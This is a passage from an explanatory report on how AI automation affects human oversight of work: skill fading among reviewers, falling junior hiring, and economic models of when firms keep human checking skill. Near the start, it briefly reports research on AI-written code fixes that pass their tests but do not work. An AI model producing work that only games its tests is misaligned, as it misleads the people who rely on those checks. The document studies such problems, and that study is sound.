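But a company undoes a change only after someone notices the fault. The shop might not discover its double refunds until the accounts fail to balance, and a security hole can stay hidden until somebody exploits it. Reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but the number of pull requests rose by a factor of about 1.8. The study has no direct record of defects or outages, and people still reviewed two thirds of the pull requests, though often without comment. It is therefore much better evidence for reading less than for not reading at all.

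Tests have a similar limit when the same AI system writes both the code and the tests, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on AI-written fixes that pass their tests but do not work. A separate AI reviewer may catch some of these errors, but developers often check its comments too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 89 percent of developers checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, which takes some understanding of the code.

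Chan and colleagues give more reasons why automation could improve oversight. Agents leave detailed logs, companies can monitor agents more closely than employees would tolerate, and researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on checking. But they add that companies may prefer to use that time to advance their AI systems faster. The company with the doubled target used its gains mainly to produce more code, and its reviewers fell behind.

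Relying on tests and AI reviewers is easiest to justify where a failure shows quickly and is easy to undo, as in a prototype, and hardest to justify for deciding what the program should do. Better automated checks also give a firm less reason to pay for human skill, although people need some of that skill to design the checks. Before anyone can add a test for the double refund, a person or an AI system has to think of the customer who presses the button twice, and a developer who has dealt with that problem in her own code is more likely to think of it.

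## Hiring, job moves and the supply of future reviewers

A developer who asks about the second press of the button probably learned to do so early in her career, when her own code failed and a colleague explained why. Entry-level jobs teach such lessons as a by-product. At the law firm, a trainee drafts a supply contract because the firm needs one. A senior lawyer sends it back with a note that the price cap is missing, and after enough of these notes the trainee learns to look for the cap. If an AI system writes the drafts, the firm no longer needs the trainee's work, and this training stops even though nobody decided to stop it.

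Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, describes this mechanism in general terms. Junior workers learn what a correct result requires by producing things and running into errors. Automation can strain oversight immediately by increasing the amount of work to check, as it did at the software company with the doubled target. The supply of reviewers would fall only years later, when the juniors whom nobody hired or trained would have become senior. This prediction is still untested, and employment data can show only whether there are fewer juniors.

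### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The most discussed figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

The researchers sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI, using an earlier study's GPT-4 ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. The ratings describe what AI could do in an occupation, and employers in the most exposed occupations may not use it at all.

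Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. If those jobs had kept pace with the rest, there would have been 110, which puts the actual number 19 percent lower. About half of this widely quoted 19 percent gap comes from growth in the other jobs, and the rest comes from the fall in exposed jobs. By the same calculation, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

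Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Employers were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before. The young people who were not hired may therefore be a case of never-skilling.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined how people use Claude for each occupation's tasks. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do the tasks for them, but not in those where they mostly worked with Claude. This makes AI a more plausible cause, because there is no obvious reason a general slump would follow that pattern.

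Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US government data and also found fewer early-career hires in exposed industries, in most sectors of the economy. Gan describes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger of the résumés of about 65 million American workers. At firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI, the number of juniors fell about 9 percent behind the number at other firms in the year and a half after early 2023, while the number of seniors kept to its earlier trend. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause either.

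### Remote work, interest rates and education

Jobs that AI can do can often be done from home too. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), which Gan summarises, Lambert and Schindler estimated how hiring varied with whether AI could do a job and with whether people could do it from home, holding the other factor constant each time. Once they accounted for remote work, the link between AI and hiring shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The link between remote work and hiring remained when they accounted for AI. A plausible reason is that newcomers are harder to train remotely.

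The timing also raises doubts about whether AI is the cause. Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. He suspects remote work is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also reject AI as the explanation and argue that occupations exposed to AI are concentrated in sectors sensitive to interest rates, which rose from March 2022.

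Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. For firms with records since 2018, the table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Held constant | Gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
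| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work, by Lambert and Schindler's measure | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap in the payroll data, although the measure of sensitivity to rates mainly reflects goods-producing industries and may suit office work poorly. Remote work also explains little of the gap. When the payroll researchers followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. The two studies probably disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and defined juniors by role, whereas the payroll study defined them by age.

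Holding education constant halves the gap. This adjustment may remove the effect of something else that hurt graduate jobs in general, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But it may also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is particularly good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. The researchers treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

They also compared the payroll data with a national survey that runs to 2024. For the economy as a whole, the survey shows a gap of 2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 in the payroll data for the same years. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are close, at 21 and 23 points. Many lawyers, accountants and programmers work in these sectors, so the evidence for a gap looks strongest where the supply of skilled reviewers is a concern.

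The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years both for young graduates and for young people without a degree, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The institute concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. This is a good argument against blaming AI for youth unemployment in general, but a weaker one about trainee lawyers or junior programmers, since employers could be cutting those jobs because of AI while something else raises unemployment among all young people.

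The cause of reduced trainee hiring matters for oversight mainly because it determines the remedy. Trainees who aren't hired will be missing from the reviewers of 2036 whether the cause is remote work or AI, but changing how firms use AI would restore only the hiring lost to AI.

### What a hiring gap leaves open

An employment gap is a difference in the number of people employed, and several things could keep it from leading to a gap in expertise. Young people may be learning the same work at start-ups, which the payroll sample mostly misses. Many jobs exposed to AI, such as receptionist or filing clerk, rarely lead to overseeing professional work. The juniors firms do hire may also get more attention from their seniors than those in earlier, larger intakes did.

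The gap could equally understate the problem. If a firm hires as many trainees as before but lets AI do their drafting, payroll data will show no drop in hiring, even though the trainees may never learn to draft.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice and mentoring. Employers in those occupations seem to want more people whose judgement came from practice, but in jobs exposed to AI they are hiring fewer people who might acquire that judgement. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. They inferred what an occupation requires from its descriptions and did not test workers' knowledge.

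### Sorting tasks into producing and judging

Gan had a language model score each of the 19,265 O\*NET task descriptions from 0 (evaluation) to 100 (execution) without seeing the task's occupation. Tasks such as writing, calculating or building score high, and tasks such as auditing, approving or diagnosing score low. The score doesn't depend on difficulty, so complex surgery counts as execution and checking a document against a fixed standard counts as evaluation. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with core tasks counting double.

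Four people then scored a random sample of 200 tasks. Their average scores correlated well with the model's (0.81), but any two of them differed by about 24 points on a typical task. The scores are therefore more reliable for whole occupations, which average about two dozen tasks, than for single tasks.

White-collar occupations that involve a lot of execution have grown more slowly than others. Between 2022 and 2025, an occupation that scored ten points higher on execution grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly. The difference was nearly the same between 2016 and 2019, before generative AI, and the pattern goes back to at least 2012. Most of the difference is between broad families of occupations, such as office support compared with management or health care, and little of it remains within a family. These figures don't show that AI is moving people from producing to judging.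 Margondai and colleagues find that shift in experiments but barely in labour-market data.

Gan also tested whether employment had fallen among people aged 22 to 30 in execution-heavy occupations, relative to people aged 35 to 64, and found no such fall. But the test covers only people who have a job or are looking for one, and it misses those who never entered the occupation. It therefore can't contradict the payroll finding, which is about hiring.

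The scores describe jobs, so they can't show how well anyone judges work. Accountants, for example, rank relatively high on evaluation, but AccComp's accountants would have had the same score when they understood depreciation as when they were sending in reports they could not explain. A first-year trainee and a partner in the same occupation also get the same score, because O\*NET has only one description of their occupation. Measuring the supply of reviewers would require testing whether people in these jobs can catch planted errors.

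### A conference that drafted its authors as reviewers

At ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose area chairs had too many papers to handle, reviewed submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, according to Gan. From 2025, at least one author of every submission had to register as a reviewer. Partly because of this rule, the number of reviews rose 16-fold, and each paper still got about four.

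The evidence on whether the reviews became worse is less clear. Their average length rose from 404 words in 2019 to 507 in 2022 and was 439 in 2026. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, but nearly all of that drop had happened by the 2023 conference, probably too early for AI to explain it. Scores matched later citations less closely for the 2024 and 2025 conferences than for earlier ones, but the newer papers have had little time to collect citations, which could weaken the match even if reviewers were as good as before.

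The ICLR case offers no evidence on pay, since conference reviewing is a duty rather than a job. It does suggest that reviewers can stay in practice by continuing to do the kind of work they review. ICLR's new reviewers still write papers, whereas the lawyer who moved from drafting to reviewing no longer writes contracts. This advantage shrinks as AI writes more of the papers.

### How long a shortage takes to appear

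*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a firm in which juniors do the work that written instructions can cover and seniors do the work that takes judgement. AI gradually takes over some tasks of both kinds. Juniors become seniors only by practising without AI on tasks that AI can't yet do. The firm therefore trains fewer seniors when it employs fewer juniors or when its juniors hand more of their work to AI.

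In the model's main scenario, the firm has too few seniors from 2032, and by 2035 it trains new ones at about a third of the earlier rate. Almost all of that drop comes from juniors handing their work to AI. The number of juniors starts to recover after 2027, so the firm runs short of seniors while it is adding juniors. The firm loses 1.5 percent of its work to the shortage in 2035 and 9 percent in 2050.

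These dates depend heavily on numbers Catrinescu had to assume, such as how fast AI developers learn to automate work that takes judgement. If the firm's AI system also learns from its own seniors, for example, no work is lost by 2035. The model also doesn't fully match the payroll data. It has senior employment falling by mid-2026, but the data show it flat or rising in exposed occupations.

A hypothetical profession shows the delay more simply. As in the model, it takes about ten years to become a senior, and 5 percent of seniors retire each year. The other numbers are invented. The profession hires 100 juniors a year, and 50 of them eventually become seniors who can review other people's work. It has 1,000 seniors, of whom 50 retire each year, so the number is stable:

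seniors next year = 0.95 × seniors this year + newly qualified seniors

If employers cut hiring to 80 juniors a year and half of these still qualify, the number of seniors does not change for ten years, because everyone who qualifies in that time began before the cut. After that, 40 people a year replace the 50 who retire, and the total falls slowly towards 800, where 40 retire each year. The last column shows what happens if employers keep hiring 100 juniors a year, but AI does so much of their work that only 25 of them learn to review.

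| Years after the change | Seniors if hiring falls to 80 | Seniors if only 25 in 100 qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 955 | 887 |
| 20 | 920 | 799 |
| 30 | 872 | 679 |
| 40 | 843 | 607 |

If the profession needs 950 seniors, the cut in hiring causes no shortage until year 16. Even if employers notice the shortage at once and go back to hiring 100 juniors, the number of seniors keeps falling for another ten years, to 888, because the new recruits have yet to qualify. A single firm could hire seniors from its competitors in the meantime, but that would not add any seniors to the profession.

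The real delay could be shorter, because the last column assumes that AI affects only juniors who start after the change. In practice, it would also take work from those halfway through their training. Catrinescu's firm runs short as early as 2032 because the model has no waiting period, so the number of new seniors falls as soon as juniors get less practice. But there may never be a shortage if better automated checks reduce the need for reviewers, or if juniors learn to review in fewer than ten years.

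The last column is also based on the assumption that people learn less when AI helps them, but whether they do depends on the kind of help. Catrinescu cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Compared with a control group, students with unrestricted access to an AI model did 48 percent better on practice problems but 17 percent worse in a later exam without AI. Students whose version withheld solutions and prompted them to do the work themselves did 127 percent better in practice and no worse in the exam. Students on one course are a poor guide to a ten-year apprenticeship, but the result is consistent with the one for the Polish endoscopy trainees, who also had to do much of the work themselves.

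### Whether the remaining work becomes more expert

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), as summarised by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, offers a more optimistic view of what automation does to skilled jobs. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the rest of the job demands more expertise on average. Fewer people can do it, so employment may fall while pay rises. If the machine takes over the expert tasks instead, pay may fall. A lawyer whose AI system writes only the standard clauses would spend more of her day on the terms that take judgement, and her expertise would become more valuable.

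The evidence on pay is mixed. Between 2019 and 2025, average pay grew faster, and employment more slowly, in white-collar occupations with more execution. Autor and Thompson would expect this if automation removed the simple parts of those jobs. But Gan points out that the average also rises when the lowest-paid workers leave first, even if nobody gets a raise. In the payroll data, base pay changed little with exposure to AI. Gains and losses may have cancelled out, or employers may be slow to adjust salaries. The data also leave out bonuses and shares.

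Even if Autor and Thompson are right, the benefit goes first to people who already have the expertise. Trainees learn on the standard clauses. When AI takes these over, newcomers face a more demanding job with fewer easy tasks to start with. Higher pay would give young people a better reason to become experts, but they would still need somewhere to practise.

According to Catrinescu, IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff. It also shifted those jobs from coding towards work with customers. This may teach recruits what a program is supposed to do, which a reviewer has to know, but it probably won't teach them to find faults in its code.

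## Economic models of a firm's choice to keep human skill

A firm that hires trainees today to have reviewers in ten years, or pays lawyers to draft contracts by hand when an AI system could write them, spends money long before it sees any return. In several economic models, a firm knows exactly how fast its staff's skill fades and chooses how much to spend on keeping it. In most of these models, the firm still lets some skill fade. The models are useful for working out what follows if skill fades and what an employer would need to know before deciding, but they are not evidence that skill is fading at any real firm.

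### A score for finding errors

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. At the law firm, this could be a program that scans finished drafts for missing terms. Gan and Gan gauge the staff's skill with d′ ("d prime"), a standard measure of how well people tell a signal from noise. The share of errors caught doesn't show skill, because even an unskilled reviewer can catch every error by rejecting every contract.

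Imagine that the reviewer privately scores every contract for how suspicious it looks. The scores of sound contracts form a bell curve, and those of faulty contracts form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. She flags every contract above some cut-off. The distance between the middles of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′, and a firm can calculate it from two rates:

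d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty contracts she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones she flags. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. If she flags faulty and sound contracts equally often, her d′ is zero. If she merely becomes more suspicious of everything, both rates rise and d′ stays the same.

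Several sources of evidence add up, provided they are independent, but it is the squares that add:

d′² = what untrained people notice + skill + what the checker contributes

Four equally good independent sources therefore only double d′, just as averaging four measurements halves the typical error. When the checker is unavailable, its term is zero. The table shows the calculation for one of Gan and Gan's examples, in which 5 percent of sound cases set off a false alarm.

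| Who is checking | Errors detected | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 12.6% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Staff alone | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Staff with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Staff alone, if they are to detect 90% | 90.0% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

For the staff alone, d′ is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. With the checker, z(91.1%) is about 1.35, which raises d′ to 2.993. The checker contributes the difference between the squares, 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25, or about 70 percent of the total. The staff's skill is their squared d′ minus that of untrained people, 2.71 − 0.25 = 2.46. To detect 90 percent of errors without the checker, they would need 8.56 − 0.25 = 8.31, about 3.4 times their current skill. A manager who sees 91.1 percent of errors caught on a normal day could easily underestimate that gap.

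### Why a better checker makes skill worth less

Suppose training raises the staff's skill by one unit, from 2.46 to 3.46. Without a checker, the share of errors detected rises from 50 to 61 percent. With the checker from the example, it rises only from 91.1 to 93.5 percent, and with a much better checker, one that contributes 16 instead of 6.25, it rises from 99.6 to 99.7 percent. The training costs the same in each case but adds less to detection when the checker is better. A firm that weighs costs against benefits will therefore buy less training after it improves the checker.

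Gan and Gan prove that this holds at every level of skill if the false-alarm rate is above 2.28 percent. Below that rate, the opposite can happen. A reviewer who is allowed very few false alarms needs strong evidence before she flags a contract. A little evidence therefore hardly helps her, and each further piece helps more than the last until she detects a fair share of errors. For example, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, one unit of skill raises an untrained person's detection rate from 3 to 11 percent. If she also has a weak checker that contributes 2 units, the same unit of skill raises the rate from 20 to 30 percent. This exception matters little in practice, because it disappears once the checker and an untrained person together detect at least half of the errors, and few firms would rely on a checker worse than that.

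The assumption that the sources add up is more doubtful. A program that marks every unusual clause may help a lawyer who knows which ones are dangerous far more than it helps a newcomer, so a better program could make the lawyer's skill more valuable. Gan and Gan suggest checking whether the program adds more to the d′² of skilled reviewers than to that of others. If it does, their result may not apply.

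### Three firms whose checker fails

Skill changes over time in the model according to a simple rule:

skill next period = survival rate × skill now + what practice and training add

In Gan and Gan's main simulation, 85 percent of skill survives each period, so staff with a skill of 2.46 must regain about 0.37 every period to stay at that level. The organisation can pay to train them or to have them do some of the work by hand. It knows how fast skill fades, bears all the harm from missed errors, and minimises the sum of that harm and its own spending. The checker is down 20 percent of the time, in outages averaging about eight periods.

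The table compares three such organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. In each, the checker works for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Skill kept | Detected while it works | Detected when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
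| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses fewer than 1% of errors on a normal day, but almost 80% when the checker first fails. By then its staff are only slightly better than untrained people. It had given up all practice on routine work and kept a little training, because the first units of training cost less than practice. The organisation starts rebuilding skill at once, and after ten periods it is only about 6 points behind the organisation with the weakest checker.

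All these percentages come from a simulation, and nobody has measured them. Gan and Gan chose the survival rate, the costs and the length of the outages for illustration. They prove the direction of the effect in a simpler, two-period version of the model, but its size could be quite different at a real firm. The 21.5 percent figure is a worst case because it follows a long spell without an outage. The best-equipped organisation detects about 28 percent of errors in the first period, averaged over all simulated outages.

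Its choice is defensible because, over a long run that includes outages, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. Unlike AccComp's accountants, this organisation knows what it is giving up, so a warning about fading skill would not change its decision.

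To plan for a checker's absence, an organisation needs to know whether outages tend to last, as well as that the checker is available, say, 80 percent of the time. If outages do tend to last, training that begins during one may still be useful before the outage ends. If a failure today does not change the chance of one tomorrow, the organisation has no more reason to train during an outage than at any other time.

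### A reserve for the time before help arrives

If a firm starts training people only after the checker fails, contracts keep arriving while they learn. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation needs at the start of an outage to get through the training period.

Suppose the staff need a skill of 1 to meet the firm's target, they lose 10 percent each period, and new training first helps four periods after the checker fails. If they start at exactly 1, they meet the target in the period when it fails, then fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three. To still have 1 in the last of these periods, they have to start with

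1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

In general, the starting level is the required skill divided by the survival rate once for each period of delay after the first, so the reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took twelve periods to help, the staff would have to start with about 3.2 times the required skill. The staff in the first example would need a skill of 8.31 to detect 90 percent of errors, and even with the four-period delay they would have to start with 11.4.

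Training that is already under way reduces the reserve a firm needs. If people now in training will add 0.1 each period, they will exactly replace what the staff lose, and a starting level of 1 is enough. In the hypothetical profession that cut its hiring, the juniors hired before the cut supplied this added skill. The reserve can also be smaller if checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice, or if the checker is back before the four periods are over. The calculation doesn't depend on how the firm makes its decisions, but a firm can use it only if it knows how fast its staff lose skill and how long training takes.

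### The cheapest policy and a minimum standard

An organisation that minimises expected cost has less reason to prepare for a checker failure the less often the checker fails. A minimum standard, such as detecting at least half of all errors whenever the checker is down, applies however rarely that happens. Minimising expected cost and meeting the standard can therefore require different amounts of skill, even when the organisation bears all the harm.

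Gan and Gan calculate the cost of meeting this standard. The organisations with the weakest and middle checkers already meet it. The one with the best checker would have to spend more, raising its cost per period by 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units. That is still well below the 1.203 that the organisation with the middle checker pays. In this example, then, the standard gives a firm no reason to avoid the best checker, because the firm can use part of the savings to keep its staff in practice.

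Many firms bear only part of the harm their errors cause. If the law firm misses a price cap, the client pays the higher prices, and the firm may lose only the client's future business. In the simulation, an organisation that has the middle checker and bears 30 percent of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57, compared with 2.46 if it bears all the harm. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff detect 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent. Full liability would remove this reason for neglecting skill, but the organisation with the best checker already bears all the harm from the errors it misses and still falls below the standard.

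With a minimum standard, the firm also doesn't have to estimate how often rare failures occur, which its own records seldom show. The standard also protects better if errors are more common during outages, for instance because a software update both disables the checker and introduces faults. However, someone has to choose the minimum. The firm can use the model to calculate what a given level costs, but not to decide whether catching half of all errors is too little for a supply contract or more than a routine letter needs.

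### Testing with planted errors

To use these models, a firm has to measure its staff's skill. Gan and Gan propose giving reviewers cases they haven't seen before, some to review with the checker and some without it. Where real errors are too rare, the firm plants known errors in work that somebody has already verified. It also has to include cases without errors and count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score.

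At the law firm, a senior lawyer could take closed files and plant the most important errors in some of them, while a colleague confirms that the rest are sound. The reviewers would then work with the same information they would have in a real outage. If the checker is most likely to fail on unfamiliar kinds of contract, the test files should be unfamiliar too.

The firm should test the checker alone on the same files. If the reviewers used its results fully, and their errors were independent of its errors, it would raise their d′² by its own d′². If its d′² is 6.25 alone but it adds only 4 to theirs, the missing 2.25 could reflect automation bias, or the reviewers and the checker may tend to notice the same errors. The gap may also arise partly because the checker only passes or fails a contract instead of giving it a score. Repeating the test on current work can reveal that the checker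 has got worse, for example because the firm has taken on clients whose contracts the checker can't handle.

Such tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound files, the standard error of d′² is about 0.8. That is precise enough to distinguish the 2.71 the staff have from the 8.56 they would need to detect 90 percent of errors, but not to detect the loss of 0.37 from one period without practice. To detect that loss, a firm would have to wait longer between tests or pool the results of many reviewers. At two hours per contract, as in the earlier example, 200 files would take 400 hours. A small law firm could do enough testing to find out whether its reviewers are far below the target, but probably not enough to measure how fast they are losing skill.

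Gan and Gan suggest a staggered rollout to find out whether the checker causes the loss. An organisation tests all its teams, gives them the checker one at a time in random order, and repeatedly tests everyone with the checker off. The teams still waiting show what would have happened without it. Neither colonoscopy study of doctors before and after AI had such a comparison. Because every team eventually gets the checker, the analysis has to separate its effect from other changes over time.

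The organisation could also assign extra training at random to test whether it makes up for the lost practice. It would count against the theory if people practised less but still performed as well unaided, since skill in that job would then last longer than the model assumes. It would also count against the theory if a little training kept unaided performance stable, since relying on the checker would then do little harm.

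### A loss the firm can see coming

The checker in these examples only looks for errors. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker who uses AI to do the task itself. She practises only in the part of her work she does without it, and her skill gradually settles at

skill = full potential × (1 − share of work done with AI)

In one model, an analyst who uses AI half the time ends up with half the skill she could have had. Part of AI's contribution is the same for every user, and part grows with the user's skill. The last hours handed to AI add less than the first, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

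An example shows why a firm might accept the loss. Suppose a worker produces 1 unit a year at full skill, and an AI tool helps novices and experts equally. If the tool is moderately useful and the other values are those behind one of Caosun and Aral's figures, the firm's best choice is to do 12.5 percent of the work with AI. Output immediately rises to about 1.11, then declines as the worker's skill fades to 0.875. It drops below 1 after about seven years and settles at 0.98. A firm that discounts the future by 10 percent a year still gains overall, because the gains in the first seven years outweigh the small permanent loss that follows. Anyone who tracked only output would see it above its original level for those seven years, even though the worker's unaided performance was falling from the start.

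When a manager decides how much a worker uses AI, the worker may prefer a different amount. Caosun and Aral compare a manager who expects to stay for three years with a worker who plans a ten-year career. In their example, the manager has her use AI for 26 percent of the work, while she would choose 14 percent, and her skill settles at 75 percent of her potential instead of 86 percent. They call it an "augmentation trap" when such a decision leaves the worker worse off over her career than she would have been without AI. Paying managers partly by how skilled their staff are several years later would reduce the conflict. So would a workflow that uses the worker's judgement, such as having associates write their own analysis before they see the AI's version.

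Catrinescu applies the same idea to a whole firm. In every scenario of the model, wage savings grow whether or not juniors are still learning, so a manager can't tell from the wage bill that the firm is running out of future seniors.

Newcomers can fare much worse than experienced staff. If AI helps beginners far more than experts, beginners use it more, learn less and then need it even more. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, people who start with less than about a third of their potential skill eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above that level use AI sparingly and reach their full potential. This supports letting trainees work unaided before they get AI, as Airbus does with manual flying. The threshold, however, depends entirely on the numbers chosen for the example.

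The weakest assumption is that using AI always reduces skill. The students whose AI tutor withheld solutions and the endoscopy trainees who learned with detection software may be counterexamples. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their results don't apply where AI teaches, and that someone who gives up routine coding may become better at designing systems. That gain would matter for oversight only if the new skill also helped a reviewer find errors.

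In their model, a worker who gives up AI regains half of her lost skill in about 2.3 years, but people may not give it up. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population whose members copy more successful peers. A period of low prices can lead many of them to adopt AI, and they may still depend on it after the price returns to its old level, because they have lost the skill that made working without it attractive. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a similar loop and adds that practising while using AI weakens the loop, and that with enough practice the population can no longer get stuck depending on AI.

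### Workers who can leave

A firm that gives a worker practice may lose her to a competitor. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) examines this risk in a two-period model. The AI system produces more than the worker when it works, but it sometimes fails. She then has to do the task alone. The firm decides how much of the work she does. Giving her more work lowers output in the first period but improves her skill in the second.

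Singh and colleagues distinguish how good the system is when it works from how often it works. A more reliable system gives the worker fewer chances to practise alone, so she must be involved in more of the remaining work to keep her skill. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of their examples, she must take part in 57 percent of the work if the system fails 45 percent of the time, and in 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time. Yet a firm with a reliable system has less reason to involve her, because it will rarely need her skill.

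If workers can't leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn and are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. This decision doesn't depend on how good the system is when it works. In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a better checker directly reduces the value of skill, because people also contribute while the checker works. Gan and Gan's assumption fits everyday oversight better, since reviewers contribute while the AI system is working whenever they read drafts it has completed. Singh and colleagues' assumption fits a remote operator who takes over when a driverless car gets stuck.

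If workers can leave and every firm pays the same wage for the same skill, a firm can attract workers by offering work that builds skill. This appeals most to workers who are nearly as good as the AI system, because a little more skill raises their future pay the most. The firm may then give the practice to them and have the AI do the beginners' work. That would hurt the supply of reviewers, because beginners are the ones who still need to learn.

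Two identical firms can also make opposite choices. In one example, one firm involves its workers fully, while the other doesn't involve its workers at all and hires people the first has trained. The second firm earns about 4 percent more per worker. Relying on competitors for experienced reviewers is therefore a problem, because some firm has to train them and may earn less for doing so. If workers care little about how much a job teaches them, both firms train less than a firm whose workers can't leave.

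Singh and colleagues have not tested these predictions on real firms. They also assume that anyone at least as good as the AI system keeps her skill without practice. Their model therefore leaves out deskilling among the best lawyers, whom a firm may most want as reviewers.

### Theory without practice

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, look at the whole economy. They expect AI to make work cheap and the checking of work scarce, partly because juniors lose the routine work they learn from, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop". They describe how expertise grows with an equation that, in words, is

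change in expertise = learning rate × education^γ × (practice + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − loss

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher in fields where theory matters more. The number σ, also between 0 and 1, measures how realistic a simulation is. If σ is 0.5, two hours in the simulator replace one hour of real work.

Because the equation multiplies education by practice, neither can fully replace the other. Suppose both matter equally, so that γ is 0.5. If AI takes over three quarters of the juniors' practice, they gain new expertise half as fast, and they would need four times as much education to compensate. If all real and simulated practice disappears, no amount of education produces expertise. By contrast, Gan and Gan's model adds practice and training together, so enough training can replace practice completely, provided it teaches people to find errors.

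Catalini and colleagues assumed this difference rather than deriving it from data. They chose an equation in which theory needs practice, and this leads to the bleak result for juniors. The assumption fits Bainbridge's doubts about classroom teaching, but a firm would have to find out how far it holds for its own work. Catalini and colleagues are hopeful about simulation, which AI could make cheaper and more realistic. Juniors would then have to spend time practising that they once spent earning, and somebody would have to pay for that time.

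The paper also predicts that experts will speed up their own replacement, because each correction a reviewer makes can become training data for the next system. This would reduce the need for reviewers as well as the supply. The paper's argument that there will still be a shortage of reviewers depends on AI's abilities growing faster than people's capacity to check them.

### When losing the skill is acceptable

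Gan and Gan accept that people have given up many skills without regret, and that a firm has no reason to pay for a skill it will never need. An organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve if a second check still works when the usual one fails, or if it can safely postpone the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time. A supply contract, for example, can usually wait until the checker is running again. AccComp called in the vendor's consultants, and its accounting manager still considered the software well worth having.

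During an outage, reviewers can hold back only the contracts they suspect, and flag them on weaker suspicion than usual. If the organisation with the best checker lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent, its staff detect 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. They would also delay 40 of every 200 sound contracts instead of 10. These delays may be a nuisance for a law firm, but they cost far less than keeping every reviewer in practice all year. This approach doesn't work for decisions that can't wait, such as a pilot's when the instruments disagree.

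A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose a firm's checker misses 10 out of 100 errors, and a second checker also misses 10 out of 100. If they miss errors independently, about one error gets past both. But if 8 of the first checker's 10 misses come from an outdated template that both checkers rely on, at least 8 get past both. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems of the same design are likely to share blind spots, so a firm that has one model check another may overestimate how much protection the second check adds.

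One firm can safely depend on outside consultants, but if all firms do, fewer people learn the skills needed to become consultants. Caosun and Aral point out that no single firm has a reason to prevent this.

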